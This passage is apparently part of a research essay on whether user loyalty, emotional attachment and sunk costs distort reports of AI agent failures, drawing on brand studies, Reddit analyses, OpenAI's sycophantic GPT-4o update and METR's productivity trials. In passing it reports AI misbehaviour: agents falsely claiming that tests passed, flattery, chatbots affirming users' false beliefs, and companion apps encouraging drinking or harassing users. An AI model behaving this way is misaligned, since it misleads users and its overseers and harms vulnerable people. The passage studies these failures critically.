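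Baghi and Gabrielli (2020), in *This is what matters*, came closer to this by giving people with different loyalties the same bad news. They asked 130 Italian consumers to rank ten clothing brands, including Nike, Levi's and Adidas. Each participant then imagined reading an article about misconduct by either their favourite or their least favourite brand. In one version the brand had used substandard materials and dye, which is a failure of performance. In the other it had polluted the environment, which is a failure of values. Participants then rated how likely they were to speak badly of the brand, with higher scores meaning a stronger intention:

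| What the brand did | Least favourite brand | Favourite brand |
|---|---|---|
| Used substandard materials | 4.49 | 2.80 |
| Polluted the environment | 4.85 | 5.08 |

The buffering effect was large for poor materials. The gap of 1.69 points is about 1.15 standard deviations, so a typical participant was much less inclined to criticise a favourite brand. For pollution, the gap was 0.23 points in the other direction, or about 0.18 standard deviations. With only about 32 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. Baghi and Gabrielli say a close connection aggravates the reaction to a values failure, but in this experiment the buffering effect disappeared without a clear amplifying effect. Participants were still more willing to buy from a polluting favourite than from a polluting brand they disliked (3.20 against 1.80).

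Their second experiment, with 120 people, compared a pollution scandal with an allegation that the brand had encouraged bullying, which participants considered much less relevant to them. Participants felt more betrayed by a favourite brand than by a disliked one (4.04 against 2.97). In the pollution case, those who felt more betrayed also intended to criticise the brand more, but in the bullying case this link disappeared. Across both scandals, participants still intended to criticise a favourite brand less than a disliked one (4.10 against 5.29), because their fondness for it outweighed the effect of betrayal.

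The study compared favourite brands with least favourite ones, so some of the gap may come from people enjoying bad news about a brand they dislike. For the public record of agent failures, the relevant comparison is between loyal users and indifferent ones, and that gap is probably smaller. The participants also said only what they intended to do in response to an imaginary article.

*Understanding the Opposing Role of Consumers' Brand Relationship* (Giuffredi-Kähr, Nyffenegger and colleagues, 2024) found the same division between performance and values in a meta-analysis of a much broader set of studies, covering many kinds of negative event and brand relationship. Relationships rooted in a consumer's self-concept can protect a brand when its product performs badly, but may backfire when the brand violates its values.

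Similarly, White said that an Apple fan might break with the company over working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Merlo, Eisingerich and Hoyer also note in *Immunizing customers against negative brand-related information* that commitment, love and self-brand connection don't always fully protect a company, and that even customers who love a brand can turn against it.

It can be hard to classify an agent's failure as one of performance or one of values. An agent that runs all night without making progress has performed badly, and so has one that reports passing tests it never ran, but the second agent's user may also feel lied to. Even the clothing experiment had some of this ambiguity. When participants rated how far each failure concerned the brand's values, they gave the use of poor materials 3.93, not far below the 4.53 they gave pollution. The distinction is probably even harder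 to draw when an agent explains itself and apologises in fluent English.

If the findings on brands carry over, users who identify with an agent would probably be forgiving about stalled or wasteful work and less forgiving about false reports and ignored instructions. A record that relied on these users would make agents look more dishonest and less clumsy than they are.

Mittal and colleagues found that the mix of failures differed between Reddit communities. Agents giving false accounts and social failures such as flattery were most prominent in r/ClaudeAI, a forum about Anthropic's Claude models. Agents stalling or wasting resources were most prominent in r/LocalLLM and r/LocalLLaMA, forums about running models on one's own computer. This fits the prediction if Claude's users identify with it more, but the researchers offer the simpler explanation that small models on home hardware are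 more likely to have resource problems.

A vendor's response to a performance problem can also lead users to question its honesty. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI systems to examine how opinion changed when companies released new models. After the release of Claude 4.1, the share of posts with a negative view of it rose by 6.4 percentage points, and complaints about declining performance increased the most. Anthropic had acknowledged a bug lasting from 28 to 31 August 2025 and marked it as resolved, but some users thought the problem was continuing. One of them, as paraphrased in the paper, wrote that the denial was more concerning than the bug itself.

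Another user had expected trouble as soon as the model came out and advised people to "screenshot and save everything you can so you have proof". Suspicious users are likely to keep evidence, so suspicion could produce more reports and better-documented ones. It could also produce mistaken reports, since someone waiting for a model to get worse may read a run of bad luck as confirmation. Most of the posts were about a service's quality, price or limits, and the study didn't separate out agent failures.

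### Identifying with a technology

Research on information systems has its own version of self-brand connection, called IT identity. *Me, My Self, and I(T)* defines it as the extent to which people see using a technology as integral to their sense of self. The definition concerns use rather than loyalty to a vendor, so a programmer might see working with agents as central to who they are and still change products every month. That programmer has no obvious motive to protect a vendor such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but might play down failures when a colleague says that agents are useless. A questionnaire about identity and reporting would therefore need to ask about both the product and agents in general.

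Identity can also set people against a technology. *The IT Identity Threat* (Craig, Thatcher and Grover, 2019) developed a measure of how far people experience a technology as a threat to their identity, to help explain why they resist it. Earlier explanations focused on threats to people's tasks or social structure. A programmer who takes pride in writing every line by hand could well see a coding agent as a threat to their identity and have a strong motive to publicise its mistakes.

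The bias from such critics wouldn't necessarily cancel out the bias from fans. Committed opponents probably use agents less, so they would see fewer failures themselves and spend more time sharing reports of other people's. That would draw more attention to well-known cases without revealing many new ones.

No published study appears to have compared how committed users of rival AI tools judge or report the same failure. Polarized app-store reviews aren't necessarily evidence of partisanship. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), 40.2 percent of the reviews in a group about Claude gave five stars and 32.3 percent gave one. The study suggests that the high ratings came from people who value its reasoning and conversation, and the low ones from people who ran into obstacles such as phone verification, message limits or the need for a subscription. Someone who couldn't get past phone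 verification isn't a loyal user who turned against the tool. Claude also wasn't the only tool with split reviews, and ChatGPT scored highest on one of the study's measures of the split.

Opinion about Anthropic's models on Reddit had become more favourable over time, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues wanted to know whether sympathetic users in dedicated forums were responsible. They compared posts in two forums devoted to Claude and Anthropic with posts about Anthropic's models elsewhere on Reddit. In the dedicated forums, 36.7 percent of 17,559 posts were unfavourable, compared with 28.7 percent of 1,342 posts in other communities. The shares of favourable posts were close (25.1 and 27.0 percent), so most of the difference came from the dedicated forums having a smaller share of neutral posts.

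This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fans gather in a forum to praise their tool and suppress bad news. But users go to a product's forum for help too, and those whose software works have no need to ask. The researchers' classifier also counted an explicit report of a frustrating experience as negative, even if the writer liked the product overall.

### How often different communities report failures

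Mittal and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison for agent failures in particular. They report what share of their 163,487 posts came from each of the two largest communities, and how many posts in each described a failure. r/ClaudeAI supplied 27.7 percent of the posts, or about 45,300, and 1,989 of these described at least one failure. r/LocalLLaMA supplied 29.7 percent, or about 48,600, of which 566 described one. The shares are therefore:

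- r/ClaudeAI: 1,989 ÷ 45,300 ≈ 4.4 percent
- r/LocalLLaMA: 566 ÷ 48,600 ≈ 1.2 percent

The community built around one company's product reported failures in nearly four times as large a share of its posts. For the six smaller communities, the researchers say only that each made up between 3.1 and 12.0 percent of all posts, but that is enough to set limits on their failure rates. r/Cursor, a forum about the coding tool Cursor, had 879 posts describing failures out of at most about 19,600, or at least 4.5 percent. r/LocalLLM had 88 out of at least about 5,100, or at most 1.7 percent. At least two forums about particular products therefore had much higher failure rates than the two about running models at home.

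Product forums contain relatively many reports of failure, which counts against the idea that identifying with a product mainly makes people keep quiet. Hirschman's argument would predict this, because people who want to keep using a tool would complain about it where other users and perhaps its makers will see.

It doesn't show that loyal users report more of the failures they see, because belonging to a forum isn't the same as loyalty. People post in r/ClaudeAI because they can't get Claude Code to work after installing it, are about to cancel, or want to compare it with something else. The members of r/LocalLLaMA may also be strongly loyal, since running models on your own hardware takes effort and is a matter of principle for some people. If they identify with open models more than Claude's users identify with Claude, the low share in r/LocalLLaMA could even mean that loyal users there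 don't report the failures they see.

*Unpacking Brand Fandom* describes research linking a strong self-brand connection to more sharing and advocacy. Enthusiasts may therefore write more posts of every kind, including tips, praise and accounts of what they have built. Posts like these lower the share that describes failures, even if enthusiasts report every failure they meet.

The biggest problem is that the two communities use AI differently. r/ClaudeAI has many users of a popular coding agent, while r/LocalLLaMA has long discussions of new models, graphics cards and ways to fit large models into limited memory. People who aren't running agents can't report agent failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of posts in r/ClaudeAI concern work with agents, compared with 10 percent in r/LocalLLaMA. Failures would then appear in about 7 percent of agent-related posts in r/ClaudeAI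 and about 12 percent in r/LocalLLaMA, reversing the order of the two communities.

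## Emotional attachment and the ratings users give

People can be fond of an AI system without caring about the company behind it, so their attachment may work differently from the brand identity and betrayal that consumer researchers study. This attachment could keep failures out of the public record in several ways. Users may enjoy the behaviour that harms them, as when a chatbot agrees that their friends are plotting against them. They may see the harm but worry that a complaint will lead the company to change or withdraw the model. Or they may forgive the model, as they would a friend who meant well but gave bad advice.

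Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and companion apps, and the largest study uses ratings. Clicking thumbs-down under a reply is about the easiest way to report a failure. Ratings go to the company, not the public, but companies use them to train models and decide which versions to release. If users give harmful replies a thumbs-up, the company can miss a failure that nobody outside the company knows about either.

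### Good ratings for harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that a stranger is stalking the user, declare the user's partner "toxic", or write a message to an ex that the user sends unchanged. The researchers could rarely see what happened afterwards, so they mainly measured potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could cause such a distortion. They called a distortion actualized if the user's words showed that it had happened.

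The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how common the problem was. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95 percent of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

They then graded a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of these a thumbs-up, and the researchers used that figure as the baseline. The table combines their results on ratings with the rates that Anthropic published for the December sample:

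| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, December 2025 | Thumbs-up share, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share, actualized distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Severe cases were rare, but mild ones occurred in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations. Users approved of all three kinds of risky conversation more often than of conversations in general.

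Actualized distortion of actions received lower ratings almost by definition. The grading rules generally required the user to regret an action and connect it with Claude's influence ("you made me do stupid things"), and people in that state are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, the result shows that many users who recognise the harm are willing to tell the company about it. The result for value judgments may rest on very few cases, since the researchers found no actualized examples in the December sample.

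Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators and still rated the conversations well. Like the programmers who felt sure of code with a hidden defect, people who think Claude has uncovered a plot against them don't know there is anything to report.

These ratings have serious limits as evidence about loyalty. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic expects them to do so mostly when it was notably good or bad. Clicking either button also shares the whole conversation with the company, which could deter someone who has just confided in Claude about their marriage. And a rating can't show whether the user would have preferred a more careful reply.

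Timing may explain part of the ratings gap between risky conversations and the baseline. The overall share of thumbs-ups rose from 73–76 percent in late 2024 to about 84 percent in several months of 2025. Risky conversations became more common over the same period, so they come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. Timing alone could account for at most about four percentage points of the gap, because no month's share was above 83.7 percent.

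About 1 percent of the December conversations showed some attachment to Claude, and 1 in 1,200 showed a severe form, such as treating it as a spouse. Attachment was associated with more potential for distortion and more signs that it had happened. The study's biggest limit is that it doesn't break down the ratings by attachment, so it doesn't show whether attached users give harmful conversations good ratings. New users may also rate these conversations well, since most people like hearing that they are right.

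Anthropic could check this without collecting new data. Sharma and colleagues graded the rated conversations for both attachment and distortion, so they could check whether attached users gave fewer thumbs-downs than other users when the distortion was equally severe.

### The update that testers liked and the public mocked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic, or too inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's replies during training and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, it made users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks part of the score. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the part of the score that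 had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

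The public reaction was very different from the trial. People on X and Reddit baited ChatGPT into ridiculous answers, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. One user asked whether they were among the "smartest, kindest, most morally correct people ever to live", and it replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

This counts against the idea that users keep quiet about pleasant failures, because within three days people had publicly exposed a problem that hadn't shown up in the ratings. But the people who mocked the update weren't necessarily the ones who had enjoyed it. A single compliment is pleasant, and the problem becomes obvious only when many people post screenshots of the same one. The people in the trial had also only just started using the new version, so attachment probably had little to do with its good ratings.

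OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and nothing in this episode contradicts that. The company's mistake was to treat approval as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model at Anthropic, which scores replies during training, would also favor the kind of harmful reply that users had rated highly. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a harmful reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen one was harmful. The preference model therefore didn't strongly favor harmful replies, but it didn't reliably penalize them either.

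### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and To Vima reports that the restored version was still sycophantic. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes people with free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among paying subscribers.

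Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o and 13 percent a practical dependence on it; 6.3 percent expressed both. Some people wrote as if they were in mourning. One regretted never getting to say goodbye to "Hugh", their name for the chatbot.

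These users were attached to the old model but still complained, both about OpenAI for taking it away and about GPT-5, which they called less creative, less reliable and unpleasant to deal with. One user was protective even of the replacement, writing that "it's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". People who separate the model from its maker in this way can be furious with the company without blaming the software. The companion user drew a similar distinction when she said of her forgetful agent that "he himself isn't like that".

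Attached users may therefore report many failures, but mainly those of the model that replaced their favourite. Some of the complaints may also be wrong. Campaigners described GPT-4o's successors as cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) put that claim to a clinical test and found that empathy was not what had changed. Other complaints were about ordinary performance. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a comment that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". Anyone who counted such posts after a change of model could easily conclude that the new model fails more often, even if the old one had failed just as often and its users hadn't minded.

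*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study that covers the campaign up to the end of March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7 percent mentioned trust or the relationship, 30.6 percent its style or the quality of its replies, and 29.3 percent users' rights. None of the study's eight themes is harm done by GPT-4o itself. This is unsurprising because the posts came from a hashtag for saving the model, and nearly a quarter of the posts that could be interpreted didn't fit any theme. But 4,540 posts were mainly about OpenAI's interventions in the model, such as safety mechanisms and switching to another model partway through an emotional conversation. In posts like these, users could report a measure meant to prevent harm as a failure.

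Both studies cover only what people chose to say in public, and a small group wrote much of it. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts. Those in Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. GPT-4o users who had been hurt by it or had lost interest had little reason to use the hashtag.

### Fear of losing the model

By the time of the retirement, people who loved GPT-4o had good reason to think that reports of harm could lead OpenAI to take the model away. OpenAI had withdrawn one version after complaints, and had confirmed in September 2025 that it could move sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever model the user had selected. It also faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental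 Health Harms* (2026).

OpenAI's official explanation for retiring GPT-4o was that users had moved to newer models. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that company officials had found the model's harmful effects hard to contain and preferred to steer people towards safer models. A user who told OpenAI that GPT-4o had talked them into a bad decision gave the company another reason to retire it.

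Nobody seems to have asked users whether they kept quiet for this reason. The campaign shows that they had the motive. Sharma and colleagues also describe severely attached Claude users who were distressed at the thought of losing the relationship and built systems to preserve the chatbot's identity between sessions. Such users might plausibly have stayed silent, but they might equally have complained in the hope that Anthropic would fix the chatbot.

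In the worst cases, the record may depend on someone other than the user. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* mentions a court case in which parents blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their teenage son, although OpenAI denies responsibility. The article also cites a New York Times investigation of about 50 mental health crises allegedly connected to the chatbot. Relatives and reporters don't share the user's attachment, so they can report harm that the user would have denied or excused. They are much less likely to hear about milder cases.

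### How companion users explain harmful replies

Companion apps give the clearest examples of harmful replies that feel kind. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion app Replika with invented users who had various psychological problems. The harmful replies often sounded supportive, while replies that changed the subject or set a boundary rarely did harm. When one invented user described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika promised to "help you keep this going". A lonely person could easily take that as loyalty, but the study involved no real users, so it can't show how many would.

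Users sometimes publish harmful replies without presenting them as failures. According to *Who's in Charge?*, an earlier study of Replika, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), was based on conversation excerpts that people had shared on Reddit. In one excerpt, Replika jokes about nuclear explosions, which the study describes as irresponsible because it could encourage users to treat mass destruction as entertainment. The person who posted it may just have found it funny. If so, the failure is in the public record, but a researcher would have to read the exchange to find it, because a search for complaints would miss it.

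Users are much less forgiving about behaviour they find unpleasant. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found that many people explicitly blamed Luka, the company that makes Replika, for the chatbot's unwanted sexual behaviour. Their complaint was reasonable, since according to the study Luka's own advertisements had promoted flirting and provocative selfies. Users were again blaming the company, but this time they also reported what the chatbot had done. Some of them may never have been attached to it, and other users who had confided in it may have blamed themselves and said nothing.

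The companion studies suggest that whether users report a behaviour depends more on whether they welcome it than on how attached they are. An attached user might complain about harassment but be grateful for encouragement to drink. But none of the studies measured attachment and complaints in the same people, so this is only an interpretation.

### From companions to work agents

Software development made up about 40 percent of the December conversations with Claude, and fewer than 1 percent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle. The low figure doesn't show how programmers rate a coding agent that fails them, because the researchers designed their method to ignore technical trouble. They screened out purely technical conversations at the start, and their rules for actualized distortion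 of actions excluded regret over a technical error, such as Claude deleting a user's database.

Bonds with work tools are probably weaker on average, but some users do form them. In Lai's study, 93 of the 192 posts that described practical dependence on GPT-4o also expressed an emotional bond. One professional called it "my partner in my creative business". In Wu's study, 62.7 percent of the posts that valued GPT-4o's personalised support or shared history also mentioned trust or the relationship. These posts came from campaigners, who are likely to be more attached than most people who use AI at work, so the shares among ordinary users are probably lower.

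The kind of failure probably affects ratings more than the kind of tool does. A user whose agent has deleted a project resembles the people who regretted sending Claude's messages, and ratings fell in those cases. Attachment might still lead the user to forgive the agent or to tell only the vendor, but the user would almost certainly notice the damage.

An agent that falsely reports that all the tests passed leaves its user with a false belief, and the user may give it a thumbs-up. The user may not find out until a week later, when they are unlikely to go back and change the rating. Flattery can also go unreported. It was common in Mittal and colleagues' survey, but nobody mentioned it unprompted. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an agent is honest about its work, even when its users feel no attachment to it.

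Fear of losing the model is probably a weaker motive for people who use agents at work, because a programmer can often switch to another good agent. It may be stronger for users of companion agents, who are strongly attached to agents that can do visible damage.

A vendor could measure how much attachment affects the ratings of work agents. It could use its logs to identify sessions in which the agent reported passing tests it had never run, and a short questionnaire to measure how attached each user was. If attached users gave these sessions more thumbs-ups than other users did, the vendor would still need to know who had discovered the false report before rating the session. A difference among users who had discovered it would suggest that attached users were forgiving the agent. If the difference appeared among users who hadn't, it would more likely mean that attached users rate everything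 generously, which the vendor could check against their ratings of sessions where the tests had passed.

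## Money, time and effort already spent

Suppose a user has spent six weeks setting up an agent. They have paid for a subscription, connected the agent to their email and calendar, and written pages of standing instructions. Then it sends a half-finished draft to a client. Even if the user feels no affection for the agent and their reputation doesn't depend on it, they may resist concluding that it's unreliable, because that would mean they had wasted the six weeks.

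People tend to call all of this the sunk cost fallacy, but it could have several causes. The user may hate waste, feel responsible for a bad decision, overvalue something they built, or have convinced themselves after making a choice that it was right. The evidence is better for some of these causes than for others. The user may also have good reasons to stay with the tool.

### Spending that can't be recovered

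The best-known field experiment on sunk cost used theatre tickets. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly assigned the first 60 people buying season tickets at Ohio University's theatre to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The price shouldn't have affected attendance once everyone had their tickets. Over the last five plays, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, and the early result is significant only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction.

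In another of their experiments, students imagined running an airline company and decided whether to fund a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just started selling a faster and more economical plane. When the $10 million project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the remaining money. When work had not yet begun, only 10 of 60 chose to spend the company's last $1 million on it. Some of that difference may be sensible, since a nearly finished plane is less risky than one that hasn't been started.

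Another version is more relevant to judging failures, because it measured a belief. Students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 if the company had already spent most of the money, and at 34 if it hadn't. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this optimism led people to keep spending or was a way of justifying it.

People mostly invest time in agents, and an influential 2001 paper by Dilip Soman suggested that lost time affects decisions less than lost money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 Americans. In one study, participants chose between projects. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), Soman had found that past spending had an effect of 0.32 for money and 0.02 for time. The replication found 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time, so lost time did affect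 people's choices in this scenario. In a scenario about theatre and concert tickets, money still had the stronger effect.

These choices were imaginary, and real ones may differ. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), describe a study in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour. The usual explanation for the effect, that people dislike waste, also has mixed support. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three earlier studies on it.

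The user with the six-week setup would therefore probably keep using the agent for longer than its performance justified, and might be slightly too optimistic about the next task. If the theatre result applies here, this effect would wear off within months. People might also be influenced by what others have spent. Białek and colleagues mention research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. An employee who inherits a colleague's elaborate agent could be similarly reluctant to scrap it.

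### Responsibility for a bad decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because you chose it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 students played a financial executive whose company had to back one of two product lines. Some made the choice themselves, while others read that someone else had made it. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students who had chosen the failing line gave it about $13 million, while students told that someone else had chosen it gave it about $9 million. The company's losses were the same in both cases, so a dislike of waste can't explain the difference.

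This result has been hard to reproduce. Białek and colleagues repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing better, regardless of who had picked it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that failure and one replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found "partial support" for Staw. Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. Responsibility may therefore matter in some conditions but not others.

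The effect may depend on people having defended their choice. Staw had the students who made the first decision write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left that step out, arguing that it wasn't part of the hypothesis and could itself affect the result, for example by improving people's memory of the information. But many people who introduce an agent at work have to justify it to a manager or a team.

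If Staw was right, the person who argued for the agent would respond to the email sent to the client by giving the agent another chance, and perhaps a bigger budget. A colleague who had no say in the choice would be quicker to restrict it. This matters for the public record because the person who introduced a tool may also decide whether anyone outside the company hears about its failures. They might also want to protect their self-image, as in the research on brands, but escalation requires only that they made the decision.

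### Building and choosing

Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named the IKEA effect in a 2012 paper. People who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of $0.78 to keep it, while people who received the same box already assembled bid $0.48. In another experiment, amateurs bid $0.23 for their own origami, while other people would pay only $0.05 for it. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were making or had to take it apart.

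Developers also put effort into an agent's setup by writing files of instructions, often called skills, which the agent loads automatically. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and observed another 14 developers at work. One respondent had tried ready-made skills and got the wrong folder layout and inconsistent names. The respondent's own skills had reportedly made a colleague ten times as fast, a figure the researchers treat as an illustration rather than a measurement. Pride in one's own work could inflate such a figure, but instructions written for a team's own folders should also suit that team better.

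In an analysis of 238 skill files, more than 99 percent had at least one recognisable weakness, and weaknesses that appeared early rarely got fixed. People who overvalued their own instructions would leave these weaknesses in place, but so would people who were busy, and the flaws in most software documentation also go unfixed.

The IKEA effect predicts that users will forgive an agent they configured more readily than an identical one that someone else configured. It predicts no such leniency if the setup never worked.

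Choosing a product can create dissonance even if you didn't build any of it. In Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, women rated a set of household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. They tended to think better of the product they had chosen and worse of the one they had turned down, especially if they had originally liked the two about equally. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, this happens because it's uncomfortable to remember the good points of something you rejected.

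In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in this kind of experiment. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives a toaster and a lamp the same score may slightly prefer the toaster. They will probably choose it, and their second rating may then reflect the preference they already had. The ratings would move apart even if nobody had changed their mind. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman covered experiments designed to avoid the problem and still found that choosing changed people's preferences.

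A user who hesitated between two similar agents should therefore like the chosen one more and the other less as soon as they choose, before the six weeks of setup begin. If this affects how they judge failures, they might be too lenient with their own agent and too quick to share stories about the rival's failures, which would make the record wrong about both.

### Good reasons to stay

Greta Polites and Elena Karahanna's *Shackled to the Status Quo* (2012) links people's tendency to stick with an old system when a new one is available to habit, the burden of switching and what they have already invested in the old system. People with more of this inertia also expected the new system to be harder to use and to have fewer advantages. This is closer to distorted judgement than persistence alone is, but it concerns the merits of the new system, not the failures of the one people already had.

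People also tend to stay with an option just because they already have it. *Revisiting the status quo bias*, by Xiao, Piara and colleagues, repeated four of the scenarios that originally demonstrated this tendency and found it in three. The tendency doesn't depend on the six weeks of work the user has put in.

Staying can be rational, though, because moving takes new money, time and effort, known as switching costs. Suppose a rival agent would save *b* hours a week, the user expects to keep it for *T* weeks, and moving would take *c* hours. Ignoring money, they should switch if *bT* > *c*. Time already spent on the current agent doesn't affect the decision. If moving takes 20 hours and the rival saves half an hour a week, it takes 40 weeks to recover the time spent moving, so a user who expects to change agents again in six months should stay.

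Failures matter when a user decides whether to switch agents, because they waste time and a more reliable rival would prevent some of them. A rational user can count them in full and still decide to stay. They could truthfully tell everyone that their agent sent a half-finished draft to a client and still be right that it wasn't worth replacing.

The effort a user has already spent is easy to confuse with the effort of switching, because both come from the same setup work. A user may have spent weeks writing instruction files that would work equally well with a rival tool. Switching would then take very little work, so staying because of those weeks would be a sunk cost effect. A user who stayed because the rival couldn't read the files would just be avoiding more work.

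Neither decision shows that the user misjudges failures. To show that, a researcher would need to find that people rate the same failure as less serious when they have spent more on the agent. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users gave milder severity ratings, but this doesn't establish the effect because the survey didn't measure what anyone had spent.

### Misjudging how much time AI saves

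People can overrate a tool without having invested much in it. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

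The developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut them by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had logged the times themselves, so their own records contradicted their impression.

Sunk cost is unlikely to explain much of this error. METR paid for most of the Cursor subscriptions, and only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had done none of the work, made even larger errors, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 percent. The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged how much AI changed their speed, which is hard to judge because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

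Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. A person might reasonably prefer 71 easy minutes to 60 hard ones, so developers who wrongly believe that AI makes them faster may still have a good reason to keep using it.

The slowdown itself is now history. It applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew intimately. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and its estimates went the other way:

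| Developers | Hourly pay | Time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no change, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates indicate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which created a new problem for the experiment. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

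VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* incorrectly reported that METR's follow-up never happened because developers wouldn't join. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks, though it considers the results unreliable.

The developers gave more ordinary explanations for this reluctance than loyalty. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. If that estimate was even roughly right, most people would do the same. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which sounds more like habit. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay contributed. Developers could also use any AI tool, so their reluctance isn't evidence of commitment to a particular one.

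The study still shows how records can mislead when users choose what to submit. METR's data lacked many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so the study probably underestimated the benefits. If committed users withhold failures, a public record would have the opposite bias and make agents look safer than they are.

### Buggy code and satisfied customers

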